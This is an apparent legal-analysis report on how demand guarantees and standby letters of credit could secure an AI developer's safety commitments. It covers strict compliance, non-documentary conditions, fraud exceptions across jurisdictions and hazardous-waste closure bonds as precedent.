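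Many guarantees adopt no rulebook, so courts decide from the wording how closely a statement must match the guarantee. In *Frans Maas v Habib Bank* (2001), an English case that Chivizhe discusses, the guarantee called for a statement that a company had failed to pay under its contractual obligations. The beneficiary wrote that there had been a failure to meet contractual obligations. The court rejected the demand because the broader phrase could cover a claim for damages over any kind of breach, while the guarantee covered only unpaid sums that were already fixed. The judge based this on the wording of the guarantee and said that he did not need a doctrine of strict compliance.

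In *Sea-Cargo Skips v State Bank of India* (2013), the English court held that a demand failed because of a narrower omission. A shipbuilding guarantee required the buyer to state that construction had been delayed by more than 270 days in the manner set out in a particular clause of the contract. The buyer stated that construction was more than 270 days late and that it had cancelled the contract, but it did not tie the delay to the clause. The bank could not investigate which kind of delay had occurred, so the buyer had to specify it in the demand. The court also regarded the required wording as a protection against abuse.

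South African courts took a similar approach in a dispute over defence equipment that the manufacturer Denel had sold to India. Two Indian banks guaranteed Denel's performance, and the South African bank Absa promised to reimburse them. Seven of Absa's eight undertakings required a statement that Denel had failed to meet its "warranty obligations". India's demands referred to "contractual obligations" instead. The Indian banks paid anyway and asked Absa to reimburse them. Denel went to court to stop Absa from paying, and won at first instance and on appeal, because the demands alleged a wider failure than the one the banks had agreed to cover.

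Scotland's appeal court was more forgiving in *South Lanarkshire Council v Coface* (2016). Coface had guaranteed a coal company's duty to restore an open-pit mine. After the company ran out of money, the council notified Coface that the company had broken its restoration duties. The guarantee called for notice of the breach and the cost of the works, but the council gave no figure. Coface argued that this made the notice invalid. The judges disagreed because the council had plainly stated the breach that triggered payment, and they warned against an overly technical reading.

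Chivizhe reads the Scottish decision as a departure from the strict approach, but it can be reconciled with the English and South African decisions. In those cases, the beneficiary alleged something broader or vaguer than the event the guarantee covered. The Scottish council identified the right event but left out a cost estimate, and Chivizhe says this omission did not affect the guarantor's duty to pay. Chivizhe recommends that statements about performance of the underlying contract match the guarantee more closely, because the guarantor cannot verify them.

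A court that followed *Frans Maas* would probably reject a statement that the developer "has not met its safety commitments" if the guarantee called for a statement that the developer had turned off a listed safeguard. This strictness protects the developer from a trust that wants to use the guarantee for some other grievance. It protects the developer much less from a false accusation, because a trust that is lying or mistaken can still copy the required words.

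The trust can avoid most of these problems if the guarantee includes a model statement with blanks for the date and the safeguard. The trust would then have to copy the model closely, but it would know exactly what to copy. It is also safer to set out definitions in the guarantee, even if that means repeating them, than to refer to the developer's safety framework. Hannaford Turner reports that the ICC's guide advises against importing definitions from the underlying contract, because the cross-reference can cast doubt on the guarantee's independence. With a safety framework, there is also a risk that the developer later rewrites it.

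### "Fails to maintain adequate safeguards"

A guarantee can also contain a non-documentary condition, meaning one that no document is required to prove. Under Article 7 of URDG 758, the bank disregards such a condition unless it is a date or a period of time, or the bank can check it from its own records or from an index named in the guarantee. The bank's own records are the entries in accounts it holds and don't include its general knowledge of a customer. UCP 600 and section 5-108(g) of the U.C.C. also require banks to disregard non-documentary conditions.

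A guarantee subject to URDG 758 might read, "The bank will pay the trust up to $100 million if the developer fails to maintain adequate safeguards." The condition is not a date or a period, and the guarantee names no document that would show whether it had been met. The bank also could not tell from its account records or any index whether an AI model's safeguards were adequate. It must therefore disregard the condition and read the sentence as though it ended after "$100 million".

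That leaves a promise to pay on a signed demand with a supporting statement, which the rules themselves require. The statement has to describe a breach of the underlying agreement, but the breach no longer has to involve safeguards. If the agreement also required the developer to pay the auditor's fees on time, the trust might collect the full $100 million by stating that a payment was late. The bank's one possible objection rests on Article 7, which lets it consider a disregarded condition only to check whether the data in the required documents conflicts with the data in the guarantee. The bank could perhaps point to a conflict if the trust wrote that the safeguards were fine but the fees were late, but it would have little to compare if the trust mentioned only the fees.

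If the guarantee also expressly excluded the supporting statement, the trust could collect on a signed demand alone. An American standby with the same sentence could allow this without an express exclusion, since section 5-108 doesn't require a supporting statement. If the standby named no document besides the demand, the bank would have nothing else to examine.

The developer might have agreed to the word "adequate" because it sounded protective. It would protect the developer in a lawsuit, where lawyers could argue for years about its meaning, but under a demand guarantee the bank does not consider what the word means.

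The sentence could also harm the trust. A court might read it as requiring proof that the safeguards were inadequate, and so treat the guarantee as a suretyship, which is the risk the ICC warns about. The American rule leaves room for a similar argument, because it strikes out conditions only from an undertaking that already qualifies as a letter of credit. The trust might therefore receive payment on its word or only after a trial, and neither side could be sure which until a dispute arose.

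Requiring the auditor's certificate instead avoids this uncertainty. The choice of auditor and the wording of the certificate then set the standard that "adequate" was supposed to set.

### A payment to the wrong bank

The English courts considered Article 7 in *Técnicas Reunidas v Korea Development Bank* (2020). URDG 758 had been available for almost ten years by then, but according to BCLP's *URDG 758 finally tested* (2020), take-up had been patchy, which people often blamed on the lack of court decisions. According to CMS, the law firm that acted for the winning side, Técnicas Reunidas hired a subcontractor, Sungchang, for a gas project in Saudi Arabia and paid it part of the price in advance. Korea Development Bank guaranteed that advance. Técnicas Reunidas could claim under the guarantee only if Sungchang had received the money in a numbered account at HSBC.

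Técnicas Reunidas paid the money into an account with the right number, but at the Saudi British Bank, in which HSBC then held a 40% stake. Técnicas Reunidas later ended the subcontract, alleging among other things that Sungchang had abandoned the site. When it demanded payment, Korea Development Bank refused because the money had not gone to HSBC.

Mr Justice Waksman decided that the guarantee had misnamed the account, because HSBC ran no retail bank in Saudi Arabia and had no account with that number, while its affiliate did. That was enough for Técnicas Reunidas to win. He also held that, in any event, the bank should have disregarded the condition under Article 7, because the guarantee named no document to show where the money had gone.

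This second ruling was not necessary to the result, so it does not bind later courts, but it shows how much an applicant can lose. Such a condition normally protects the guarantor and the applicant from having to refund an advance that never arrived. With the condition struck out, the beneficiary could in principle demand a refund of an advance it never paid, unless the demand was fraudulent.

Without URDG 758, the result might have been different. CMS notes that in earlier English cases, including *IE Contractors v Lloyds Bank* (1990), courts had been willing to infer that the beneficiary must confirm in its demand that such a condition was met. In the safeguards example, the trust would then have to state that the developer had failed to maintain adequate safeguards, and a complaint about late fees would not be enough. This approach is hard to reconcile with Article 7 because, as the judge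 recognized, if courts inferred a document for every condition that lacked one, the article would have no conditions left to strike out.

Korea Development Bank had also sent its rejection to the wrong party. Técnicas Reunidas had presented the demand itself, but the bank replied to BNP Paribas, which had passed the guarantee on to Técnicas Reunidas. The company learned of the rejection a day later, after the five business days had run out. The judge held that this mistake, too, would have prevented the bank from disputing the demand. Mondaq's *Reneging on a promise* presents the case as part of a move by English courts away from the older approach, under which even a small mistake by the beneficiary might excuse the guarantor.

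The ruling on notice could also affect a developer. If its bank received a defective demand and sent the rejection to the wrong address, the bank would have to pay the trust $100 million it had been entitled to refuse. The bank would then ask the developer for the money, but CMS warns that a bank in this position may find it harder to recover from its customer. The developer would have good reason to resist, since it had agreed to cover demands that complied.

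## When can payment be refused for fraud?

In the $100 million example, the bank normally has to pay if the documents match the guarantee, even if they are false. Fraud is the main exception. Without it, the trust could invent an audit certificate and collect the money. But if the exception were broad, the developer could call every demand it disputed fraudulent, and the trust would again have to win a lawsuit before being paid.

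The ICC's rulebooks leave fraud to national law. Its rules for documentary credits do not address fraud, as Gao and Buckley (2003) point out in *A Comparative Analysis of the Standard of Fraud*, and its rules for demand guarantees contain no fraud exception. Whether payment can be refused can therefore depend on which country's law governs the guarantee.

### Fifty crates of cowhair

The American rule goes back to Justice Shientag's decision in *Sztejn v J Henry Schroder Banking Corporation* (1941). Sztejn and a partner had agreed to buy bristles from Transea Traders of Lucknow, India. Their New York bank, Schroder, issued a letter of credit promising to pay part of the price on receiving an invoice and a bill of lading, which is a shipping company's receipt for cargo. Transea loaded fifty crates onto a steamship and obtained papers describing the cargo as bristles. Sztejn alleged that the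 crates held cowhair and rubbish, and sued to stop Schroder from paying.

The Chartered Bank, which had presented the papers on Transea's behalf, asked the court to dismiss the case because the papers were in order. Shientag refused, saying he would not extend the independence principle "to protect the unscrupulous seller". He agreed that a bank should not hold up payment over a dispute about the quality of goods, but here the seller had deliberately shipped no bristles at all, and Schroder had learned of this before paying.

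Nobody had yet proved the fraud. Because the Chartered Bank wanted the case dismissed at the outset, Shientag had to assume that everything in Sztejn's complaint was true. He added that if the Chartered Bank had bought the right to payment in good faith, without knowing about the rubbish, Schroder would have had to pay it.

One of his reasons does not apply to a safety bond. The bill of lading was made out to Schroder, so the cargo was part of the bank's security, and the bank had its own interest in whether the crates contained goods. A bank that guarantees an AI developer's promise has no cargo as security and relies on the developer to reimburse it, so it has little reason to investigate the trust as long as the developer can pay.

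Lawyers still disagree about how serious fraud must be under *Sztejn*. Gao and Buckley describe one camp that reads the case as covering any intentional fraud and another that limits it to "egregious" fraud, meaning conduct outrageous enough to shock a court. Shientag himself gave a hint a year later in *Asbury Park*, where one bank complained that a seller had misused letters of credit as a backup for unpaid bills. He let the payments stand, mentioned an exception only for cases where "no goods" were shipped, and remarked that fraud is among the hardest claims to prove.

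### The American statute

The fraud rule, now in section 5-109 of the *U.C.C.*, applies when the documents appear to comply but a required one is forged or "materially fraudulent", or when payment would "facilitate a material fraud by the beneficiary" on the bank or the applicant. An audit report can be a required document, because the American Law Institute and Uniform Law Commission's *Revised Article 5* (1998) defines documents to include statements of fact and opinion.

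If there is fraud of either kind, the bank may refuse to pay, but it may also pay if it acts in good faith. The drafters expected most banks to pay. Their official comments, reproduced in Justia's *2019 New Mexico Statutes* (2019), reason that a bank that refuses and then cannot prove fraud is liable to the beneficiary, while a bank that pays in good faith avoids this risk because the applicant must still reimburse it. Kelly-Louw (2022), a South African legal scholar, also treats the bank's right to refuse as separate from the applicant's right to seek a court order. In practice, the developer would probably have to persuade a judge to block payment, and would have about a week to do so.

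The issuing bank must pay some parties despite the fraud. Suppose a second bank had confirmed the $100 million standby, meaning it added its own promise to pay, and had paid the trust in good faith. The developer's bank would have to reimburse the second bank even if the trust had lied, and the developer would bear the loss. The same protection covers a bank that the standby authorized to pay, if it gave value without notice of the fraud, and certain people who acquired the right to payment innocently. According to the official comments, these parties are protected because the issuer, and ultimately the applicant, encouraged them to hand over money. A developer could reduce the risk by allowing only its own bank to pay the trust and by not agreeing to a confirmation.

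To get an injunction, the developer must satisfy four conditions:

- The law on payment obligations that the bank has already accepted does not forbid the order.
- Anyone whom the delay might hurt has adequate protection against loss.
- The developer meets the state's ordinary requirements for an injunction.
- On the information before the court, the developer is more likely than not to prove forgery or material fraud, and the party demanding payment is not one of the protected recipients.

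The protection against loss could be costly. At an interest rate of 5% a year, each month's delay would cost the trust about

$100 million × 0.05 ÷ 12 ≈ $417,000,

and the official comments include legal fees in the loss as well. The developer might have to post a bond of its own to cover these sums. It must also support its claim with evidence. The comments criticize a Minnesota court for stopping payment on a standby because of what the applicant alleged. They also warn courts against granting the same relief under another name, for instance by forbidding the beneficiary to present its documents.

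The ordinary requirements for an injunction may be the hardest to meet in a dispute between two American parties. A court normally grants one only if the applicant would otherwise suffer irreparable harm. Losing money does not usually qualify if the applicant can sue to get it back. A developer with strong evidence of fraud might still be refused an injunction if the trust were solvent and easy to sue. The developer's case would be stronger if the trust were about to give the $100 million away.

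### Salad oil and colorable rights

The word "material" rules out small lies. The official comments give the example of a seller that promised 1,000 barrels of salad oil, knowingly delivered 998 and submitted an invoice for 1,000. The lie does not justify an injunction if two missing barrels are a trivial breach, but it would if the seller had delivered only five barrels. By the same reasoning, an audit report that invented a safeguard failure would be materially fraudulent, but one that knowingly put the length of a real failure at 31 days instead of 30 probably would not be, unless the contract penalized only failures of more than 30 days.

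Under the comments, a beneficiary's claim counts as fraud only if the beneficiary has "no colorable right" to payment and no basis in fact for claiming one. A colorable right is one that someone could plausibly argue for, even if the argument would lose. The judge has to examine the underlying agreement to decide this, which the bank could not do.

This makes vague safety promises dangerous for the developer. If the agreement requires "adequate safeguards", the trust can nearly always find something to complain about, and a weak complaint is not fraudulent. If the agreement instead requires a named filter to stay switched on, and the trust has seen logs showing that it did, the trust has much less room to claim a breach. Precise wording helps the developer stop a dishonest demand and helps the trust prove a real breach.

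The required documents also affect what the developer must prove. A "clean" credit, which bankers call a "suicide" credit, requires only a demand, so no certificate or statement could be false. The developer would have to prove fraud in its underlying dealings with the trust, and the comments advise courts to be skeptical of an applicant that agreed to pay on those terms. If the credit required a supporting statement, the developer would have a particular claim to disprove.

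### The Iranian demands

In *Itek*, an example of a successful fraud claim, the First Circuit blocked payment to an Iranian bank. Itek contracted in 1977 to supply Iran's War Ministry for $22.5 million. Bank Melli, an arm of the Iranian government, guaranteed Itek's performance and the return of any down payment that Itek had not yet earned. The First National Bank of Boston backed those guarantees with standby letters of credit, which required it to pay Melli when Melli certified that the ministry had demanded payment under the guarantees.

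Under the contract, either side could cancel with three months' notice if events outside the parties' control ended the project, such as the United States cancelling Itek's export license. The ministry then had to release the performance guarantee at once.

Iran's government collapsed in early 1979, when Itek was ahead of schedule. The United States suspended the export license in April and refused to renew it in November, after Iranians had seized the American embassy in Tehran. Itek gave notice, waited and cancelled the contract on 7 March 1980. Nine days later, Melli demanded everything outstanding:

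$2,250,000 + $1,125,000 + $70,753 = $3,445,753.

Melli's best argument was that the contract referred to the United States "cancelling" the license, while the government had only suspended it and declined to renew it. Judge Breyer replied that the contract referred to what the government did, whatever the government called it. The parties had agreed in plain terms that the performance guarantee would end on cancellation, and Itek had done enough invoiced work for the down-payment guarantees to end as well. Melli and the ministry were parts of the same state and knew all of this, so they had "no plausible or colorable basis" for their demands.

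The court assumed that Melli's certificate met the terms of the credit, and the certificate's statement that the ministry had demanded payment was apparently true. The fraud was claiming money that the contract plainly said was no longer available. The court observed that a beneficiary also commits fraud by drawing on the credit when it knows that the applicant has performed every secured obligation. A safety trust would be in a similar position if it demanded payment after the developer's two-year promise had ended and the trust had accepted that the developer kept it.

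Itek also had to show irreparable harm. Its contract sent disputes to the Iranian courts, where a claim by an American defense contractor in 1980 would have been futile. A special tribunal for claims between Americans and Iran had seemed unlikely to accept its case, and by the time it seemed the tribunal might, the filing deadline had passed. An AI developer and a trust in the same country would rarely face comparable obstacles.

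In January 1980, two months before the demand, Itek's lawyers obtained an order requiring the Boston bank to tell Itek of any demand and wait several days before paying. A temporary order was already in force when Melli demanded payment, and the dispute over the injunction was still going on four years later. A developer that expected a dishonest demand could also try to obtain such an order in advance.

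Other American companies with Iranian contracts had mixed results. In *American Bell International v Islamic Republic of Iran* (1979), which Gao and Buckley discuss, the company argued, among other things, that the demand was fraudulent because a revolutionary government had replaced the one it had contracted with. The court refused an injunction. But a federal trial court stopped demands on Harris Corporation's guarantee, as Judge Hill recounted on appeal in *Harris Corp. v. National Iranian Radio & Television* (1982). Klein, a lawyer writing in the *UCC Law Journal*, warned American companies not to expect such help when their letters of credit support foreign guarantees, even if the other side engages in sharp practice.

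Itek seems to have won largely because its contract had a clear release clause. A developer could ask for one in its agreement with the trust, for example a clause barring the trust from demanding payment once the named auditor has certified a full year of compliance. The bank would ignore the clause, but a judge could enforce it if the trust's demand plainly violated it.

The court in *Itek* interpreted an older version of section 5-109, which referred to "fraud in the transaction". The drafters of the revised statute, which refers to "material fraud", quoted the case with approval. According to an ICC case digest, a later court took the view that the two phrases describe the same behavior.

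### Whose fraud counts in England?

In English law, whether a bank can refuse payment for fraud depends first on the beneficiary's honesty. The House of Lords decided the leading case, *United City Merchants v Royal Bank of Canada*, in May 1982, and it was reported in 1983. An English company, Glass Fibres, had sold equipment to a Peruvian buyer, and the Royal Bank of Canada had confirmed the letter of credit. The credit required shipment by 15 December 1976, but the goods left a day late. According to Quimbee's summary, a shipping agent acting on his own put 15 December on the bill of lading. The bank discovered the false date and refused to pay.

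The Court of Appeal sided with the bank. The House of Lords reversed it, holding that fraud is a defense to payment only if the seller or beneficiary was a party to it. Glass Fibres had not known that the date was false. The bank therefore could not rely on it, although the true date would have entitled the bank to reject the papers. (The sellers recovered only part of the price, because the rest of the deal broke exchange-control law.)

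Lord Diplock said the exception applies when a beneficiary presents documents containing material statements that it knows are untrue. He based it on the maxim that "fraud unravels all" and on the courts' refusal to help a dishonest person carry out a fraud. That reasoning does not cover an innocent beneficiary. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *American Accord* (2025) still treats the case as the foundation of English law on the fraud exception. The firm conducted the case, so it has an interest in presenting it as important, but English textbooks and courts treat it the same way.

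It is hard to prove that a beneficiary was dishonest. In *United Trading v Allied Arab Bank* (1985), the Court of Appeal asked whether it was seriously arguable that, on the available material, "the only realistic inference" was that the beneficiary could not honestly have believed in its demand. The applicants failed. To stop payment, an applicant must also show that the bank knows of the fraud, which it can usually do only by sending the bank strong evidence before the bank pays.

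Even then, an English court may consider an injunction unnecessary. If the fraud is clear to the bank, it is not entitled to charge the applicant for the payment, so the applicant can sue the bank, which is normally able to pay. If the fraud is not clear, the applicant has no right to an injunction. Mr Justice Kerr set out this dilemma in *R D Harbottle v National Westminster Bank* (1977), and later judges have often relied on it. This reasoning makes successful applications rare, though an honest bank that sees overwhelming proof may decide not to pay.

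### Singapore and the United Nations

Singapore courts can also stop payment on a performance bond for unconscionability. The Court of Appeal introduced this ground in *Bocotra Construction v Attorney-General* (1995) and confirmed in *GHL v Unitrack* (1999) that it is separate from fraud. It covers demands so abusive or unfair that a court should not let the beneficiary insist on the strict promise to pay. A beneficiary might honestly believe that the contractor did defective work and still act unconscionably by claiming the whole bond on inflated repair estimates.

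In *JBE Properties v Gammon Construction* (2010), the court was willing to treat performance bonds less strictly than letters of credit because delaying payment on them does less damage to trade. Sellers rely on letters of credit to be paid for their goods, while a performance bond is only security in case something goes wrong. The applicant still needs a strong case on the evidence available at that early stage. The parties may agree to exclude the ground, as the court held in *CKR Contract Services v Asplenium Land* (2015).

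A trust would probably insist on such an exclusion. Without it, the developer could argue that demanding $100 million for a brief and harmless lapse was unfair, even though the parties had chosen a fixed sum to avoid measuring harm. If the developer wanted proportionality, it could ask for smaller fixed payments for smaller breaches. The trust would then have a clearer idea of what it could collect than if a judge decided later what was fair.

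The United Nations Convention on Independent Guarantees and Stand-by Letters of Credit, adopted in 1995, instead lists when a bank may withhold payment. Under article 19, it must be "manifest and clear" that a document is not genuine or has been falsified, that no payment is due on the basis stated in the demand, or that the demand has no conceivable basis. A demand has no conceivable basis if, for example, the covered risk has undoubtedly not materialized or the applicant has undoubtedly performed its obligation to the beneficiary's satisfaction. Under article 20, the applicant can seek a court order if it has strong, immediately available evidence that one of these situations probably exists.

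Under the convention, an obvious mistake could be enough to refuse payment, even if the beneficiary was honest. Few countries have joined it, and the United States and the United Kingdom have not. The convention is most useful to a safety bond as a model for drafting. For example, the underlying agreement could require the trust to withdraw its demand if the auditor formally retracted its finding before the bank paid.

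### How wide should the exception be?

Flint (2019), in *Fraud, Letters of Credit, and the Uniform Commercial Code*, proposes abolishing injunctions against payment. A bank that actually knew of fraud could still refuse to pay, but the applicant could no longer ask a court to stop payment. Flint argues that the fraud exception dates from a time when merchants knew little about distant trading partners, whereas today they can check a partner's finances and reputation before signing. He reviews four recent cases and concludes that the applicants could have avoided trouble with better checks. He adds that courts mostly refuse to help such applicants, but the lawsuits still take the parties' time and money.

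Checks before signing are less useful in a long relationship. Itek could have investigated the Shah's War Ministry thoroughly in 1977 without learning that a revolutionary government would make the demand in 1980. A safety trust might also change its trustees during a two-year guarantee. Letting the bank decide whether to pay gives the developer little protection, since the drafters of the American statute expected banks to pay. Flint's argument is stronger on who should bear the risk, because the developer chooses the trust and agrees to the documents, while the bank only processes them.

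Buckley and Gao (2002), in *The Development of the Fraud Rule in Letter of Credit Law*, defend the fraud exception because it closes a loophole that rewards dishonest beneficiaries, deters fraud, and keeps letters of credit attractive to applicants. They quote the law professor Boris Kozolchyk, who asked why an honest applicant would agree to a letter of credit that a swindler could always cash. A right to sue afterwards is often worthless in trade because the swindler has disappeared by the time anyone inspects the goods.

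The last point applies only weakly to a safety trust, because it would have public trustees and a reputation to protect. Kozolchyk's question is more relevant, since a developer that volunteers a guarantee gets little in return and could easily decide against it if a court would let the trust collect on a provable lie.

Symons (1980), in *Letters of Credit*, argued for a middle position in which courts would stop payment for ordinary intentional fraud, meaning deliberate deception, without also asking whether it was outrageous. This would enforce the beneficiary's duty to be honest, but would not stop payment over innocent mistakes or contract disputes. He believed many courts were already doing this, whatever words they used.

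Contract disputes can be hard to keep out, though. In *NMC Enterprises v Columbia Broadcasting System*, which Gao and Buckley give as an example of the intentional-fraud test, a buyer complained that stereo receivers performed far below the brochure's specifications. A complaint about quality would not normally stop payment, but a laboratory confirmed the defects, and the buyer alleged that one of the seller's officers had admitted knowing about them before the contract was signed. The court granted an injunction. Disputes over AI safeguards will often involve internal messages in which somebody at the trust doubted the auditor's methods, and the developer could present those messages as evidence that the trust knew the report was false.

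The stricter test also has a weakness. According to Gao and Buckley, courts that require egregious fraud have mostly announced that standard in cases where there was no fraud at all. In *Intraworld v Girard Trust Bank* (1975), for example, the tenant of a Swiss hotel claimed that its landlord had lied about unpaid rent. But the lease allowed the landlord both to draw on the letter of credit and to end the lease, and the tenant's own lawyer had said so in writing. It is hard to predict from such cases how a court would treat a lie that was proven but less egregious.

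For a safety bond, the narrow exception looks like the better starting point, because the parties can write protections against particular lies and mistakes into the agreement, but can't easily draft terms that prevent the delay a broad exception invites. The requirement to protect the trust against loss would reduce the developer's financial gain from delay, but the trust would still not have the money when it expected it.

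### Four audit reports

Suppose the $100 million guarantee pays on the auditor's report of a safeguard failure and the trust's supporting statement. In the last case below, it pays on the trust's certificate that the developer published no safety report by the deadline. The table gives the likely results, assuming no protected bank has already paid the trust.

| What happened | American law | English law |
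|---|---|---|
| Somebody forged the auditor's report | The bank may refuse, even if the trust is innocent | The bank may refuse if the trust knew; it must probably pay if the trust did not |
| The auditor made an honest mistake | The bank must pay | The bank must pay |
| The auditor lied and the trust did not know | The bank may probably refuse | The bank must pay |
| The trust certified that there was no report, knowing that there was one | The bank may refuse | The bank may refuse if the proof is clear |

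If the trust forged the report, it could not compel payment under either legal system. The case is harder if a stranger, perhaps an activist or a competitor's employee, sent the trust a convincing forgery. Section 5-109 applies when a required document is forged, regardless of who forged it, so the developer's bank could refuse to pay. If the bank paid, the developer could sue the trust, because a beneficiary guarantees to the applicant that its documents are free of forgery.

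In England, Lord Diplock left open whether a bank must accept a forged document that is completely worthless. The Court of Appeal later declined to create a separate exception for such documents in *Montrod v Grundkötter* (2001), where the beneficiary had acted honestly. A trust that honestly presented such a document would therefore probably be paid, although the highest court has not settled the point. Singapore's Court of Appeal took the opposite view in *Beam Technology v Standard Chartered Bank* (2002) and allowed a bank to reject a document from a company that did not exist.

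The developer's best response would be to have the real auditor tell both the bank and the trust that the report is a forgery. Once the trust has credible proof, it can no longer claim to believe the report is genuine. The outcome is less clear if the proof arrives after the trust has presented its papers but before the bank has paid.

The fraud exception does not cover honest mistakes. Suppose the auditor mistakenly tested an old version of the model and reported in good faith that the safeguards were off. Because the report is genuine and honest, the bank must pay under both systems, and the developer must try to recover the money from the trust afterwards. This is probably the most important gap in the fraud exception for AI, because testing is difficult and auditors will sometimes be wrong.

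Payment might be refused for fraud if the auditor withdrew the report and the trust demanded payment anyway. An American court might find that the trust no longer had a colorable right to the money. An English court would ask whether the trust could still honestly believe in the breach, perhaps because it had other evidence. A rebuttal sent to the trust by the audited company would not be enough to establish fraud, since the trust could reasonably prefer the auditor's opinion to the company's.

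Suppose the auditor knew that the safeguards were running but reported that they were not, perhaps because a competitor had paid it. The trust believed the report. In England, *United City Merchants* directly supports payment, because the trust took no part in the lie. The trust's position would be weaker if the auditor were its agent, which is one reason to choose an auditor that neither side controls.

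American law probably gives the opposite answer. The official comments say that the fraud must be in the documents or committed by the beneficiary, and a knowingly false audit report is fraud in the documents. But the cases they quote mainly concern dishonest beneficiaries, so a court might hesitate to block payment to an innocent one. If the auditor had invented its test results but the safeguards happened to be off anyway, the document would be fraudulent, yet the trust would have a real claim. The statute is unclear about which of these facts should decide the case.

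**A false certificate of silence.** Suppose the developer published its safety report on time, and the trust read it but then certified that no report existed. This is the clearest fraud of the four. The nearest American precedent is *Roman Ceramics Corp. v. Peoples National Bank* (Judge Garth, 1983), in which a seller had to certify that its invoices were unpaid. Mr. Roman, who ran the company, knew that the buyer had already paid them, so the court held that the demand "had no basis in fact", and the bank was entitled to refuse payment.

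An English court would apply Lord Diplock's exception, because the trust itself made a statement it knew was untrue. The developer would have unusually good evidence. A dated web page could show that the report was public, and an email acknowledging the report could show that the trust knew about it. Without the email, the trust might say it had missed the page, and its carelessness would not amount to fraud.

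The trust would also have a better argument if the developer had published something incomplete, such as a two-page summary or a report with the test results removed. The trust might then argue that this was not the "safety report" the agreement required. If that reading of the agreement were plausible, the certificate would probably not be fraudulent in either country, and the bank would have to pay.

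## What happened where similar triggers secured public duties or investor promises?

No AI developer appears to have backed a safety commitment with a letter of credit, so evidence on how such triggers work has to come from other fields. American regulators have accepted letters of credit since the early 1980s as security for closing hazardous-waste sites. More recently, investors have bought bonds whose payments depend on published figures, such as a company's carbon emissions or the number of deaths in an epidemic.

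### Closing a waste site

Congress passed the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1976, after many owners had abandoned hazardous-waste sites and left contamination behind. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, wrote rules under the act that require a site's operator to show in advance that money will be available to close the site. EPA's *Standards Applicable to Owners and Operators of Hazardous Waste Treatment* (1982) records that the January 1981 version of the rules let operators use a trust fund, a letter of credit or a surety bond. Operators can now also use insurance or, if their finances are strong enough, their own promise to pay.

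Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Financial Requirements* (2013), the operator must first estimate the cost of closing the site, assuming that it closes at the most expensive point in its life and that an outside contractor does the work. The operator may not subtract what it could earn by selling the land or equipment. It adjusts the estimate for inflation every year, and a letter of credit normally has to cover the whole amount. If an estimate of $10 million rises by 3%, for example, the operator has 60 days to increase the credit to $10.3 million or find other security for the extra $300,000. It can reduce the credit only with the regulator's written approval. Parallel rules for older sites still operating without a full permit remained in the code in July 2026, according to eCFR's *Financial Requirements*.

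A trust fund gives weaker protection at first, because the operator can build it up over several years. Each annual payment is

(*CE* − *CV*) / *Y*,

where *CE* is the current cost estimate, *CV* is the current value of the fund and *Y* is the number of years left to fill it. If closure would cost $10 million and the fund holds $4 million with six years to go, the next payment is $1 million. An operator that went bankrupt before making that payment would leave the fund $6 million short. A letter of credit covers the full $10 million from the day the bank issues it.

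### What the regulator signs

The rules prescribe the letter of credit's wording, and the bank has to certify that its letter matches it exactly. States run most of the program, and their forms use the same text. For instance, the Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Irrevocable Standby Letter of Credit* (2021) copies the federal form but makes the department's director the beneficiary.

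The bank promises to pay when the regulator presents a sight draft (a written order to pay at once) and a signed statement certifying that the amount is "payable pursuant to regulations issued under authority of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act". The regulator doesn't have to tell the bank what the operator did wrong.

The short certificate contains much less than the supporting statement that the ICC's demand-guarantee rules normally require, so the bank has almost nothing to misread. But an operator that receives a copy learns very little about the accusation and would find it harder to show that a particular statement was false.

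The operator's protection comes from the regulations instead. The regulator may draw on the credit after a final administrative determination that the operator failed to close the site as its plan and permit required. The bank never sees that determination. If an official signed the certificate without one, the bank would presumably still have to pay, and the operator would have to challenge the official's decision in court.

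A safety trust could use an equally short certificate, but the AI developer would have good reason to object. A government agency needs legal authority to draw on the credit, and courts can review its actions, while a private trust is constrained mainly by its trustees and the contract. The developer would therefore want the trust to name the safeguard that failed and the date it failed.

### When the bank declines to renew

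A waste site can operate for decades, but the rules require a letter of credit to last only a year at a time. Under the prescribed text, the credit is extended automatically unless the bank notifies both the operator and the regulator by certified mail at least 120 days before it expires. The 120 days begin only when both have received the notice.

The operator then has 90 days to arrange other security and get the regulator's written approval. If it fails, the regulator has the remaining

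120 − 90 = 30 days

to collect the money. The regulations say that the regulator "may" draw after a failure to close a site, but that it "will" draw when an operator does not replace an expiring credit. If the bank grants a temporary extension, the regulator can wait, but it must draw during the last 30 days of the extension if the operator still has no replacement.

For this second kind of draw, made after the bank has given notice, the prescribed text mentions only the sight draft, so the regulator apparently does not need to sign the certificate.

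An operator can therefore face a demand for the full amount without having broken any of its closure duties, perhaps because its bank has decided to leave the business. Once the bank pays, the operator must reimburse it in cash, but the operator has not forfeited the money. An operator that chooses a letter of credit must also set up a standby trust fund, which stays empty unless the regulator draws on the letter. The bank pays directly into this fund. The trustee spends the money on closing the site, as the regulator directs, and refunds to the operator whatever the regulator releases. When the fund ends, the operator gets what is left after expenses.

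Other environmental rules give less protection. Under a rule for underground storage tanks, reproduced by the compliance publisher J. J. Keller (2022), an operator has 60 days to replace a cancelled letter of credit. If the operator does not replace it, the regulator can call for the money only if it also determines or suspects that a tank has leaked. A tank that has not yet leaked could therefore be left without security, and the operator might be in poor financial shape by the time the tank leaks.

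The waste-site clause would suit an AI safety bond well, because a developer whose bank withdrew could not escape its commitment by failing to find another. But the money would have to go into a separate fund. If the safety trust could spend it immediately, the developer would lose $100 million because of its bank's decision.

### What auditors found

The EPA Office of Inspector General's *RCRA Financial Assurance for Closure and Post-Closure* (2001) examined how nine states secured the costs of closing waste sites and caring for them afterwards. The auditors found many cases in which the arrangements seemed to work, but they also described three problems with letters of credit.

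In the first case, a state agency never received the 120-day notice that a bank was ending a letter of credit, but it found out in time and drew on the credit. Under the federal wording, the credit should have been extended automatically without that notice, but by drawing on it the agency avoided arguing the point with the bank.

In the second, a state agency tried to draw, but the financial institution refused to pay, saying it had never issued the letter, and the case went to lawyers. Whether or not the institution was telling the truth, the agency would probably have discovered the problem years earlier if it had contacted the institution when the operator first submitted the letter. A safety trust should check with the named issuer before relying on a $100 million guarantee.

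In the third case, the issuing bank failed. Federal deposit insurance does not cover letters of credit, so the letter became worthless. But the operator was still solvent and obtained another. The auditors considered this a minor problem and an example of how the system should work, because the bank and the operator were unlikely to fail together.

Their reasoning depends on the two failures being independent. Suppose an operator has a 5% chance of failing in a given year and its bank has a 0.2% chance. If neither failure makes the other more likely, the chance that both fail in that year is

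0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, or 0.01%.

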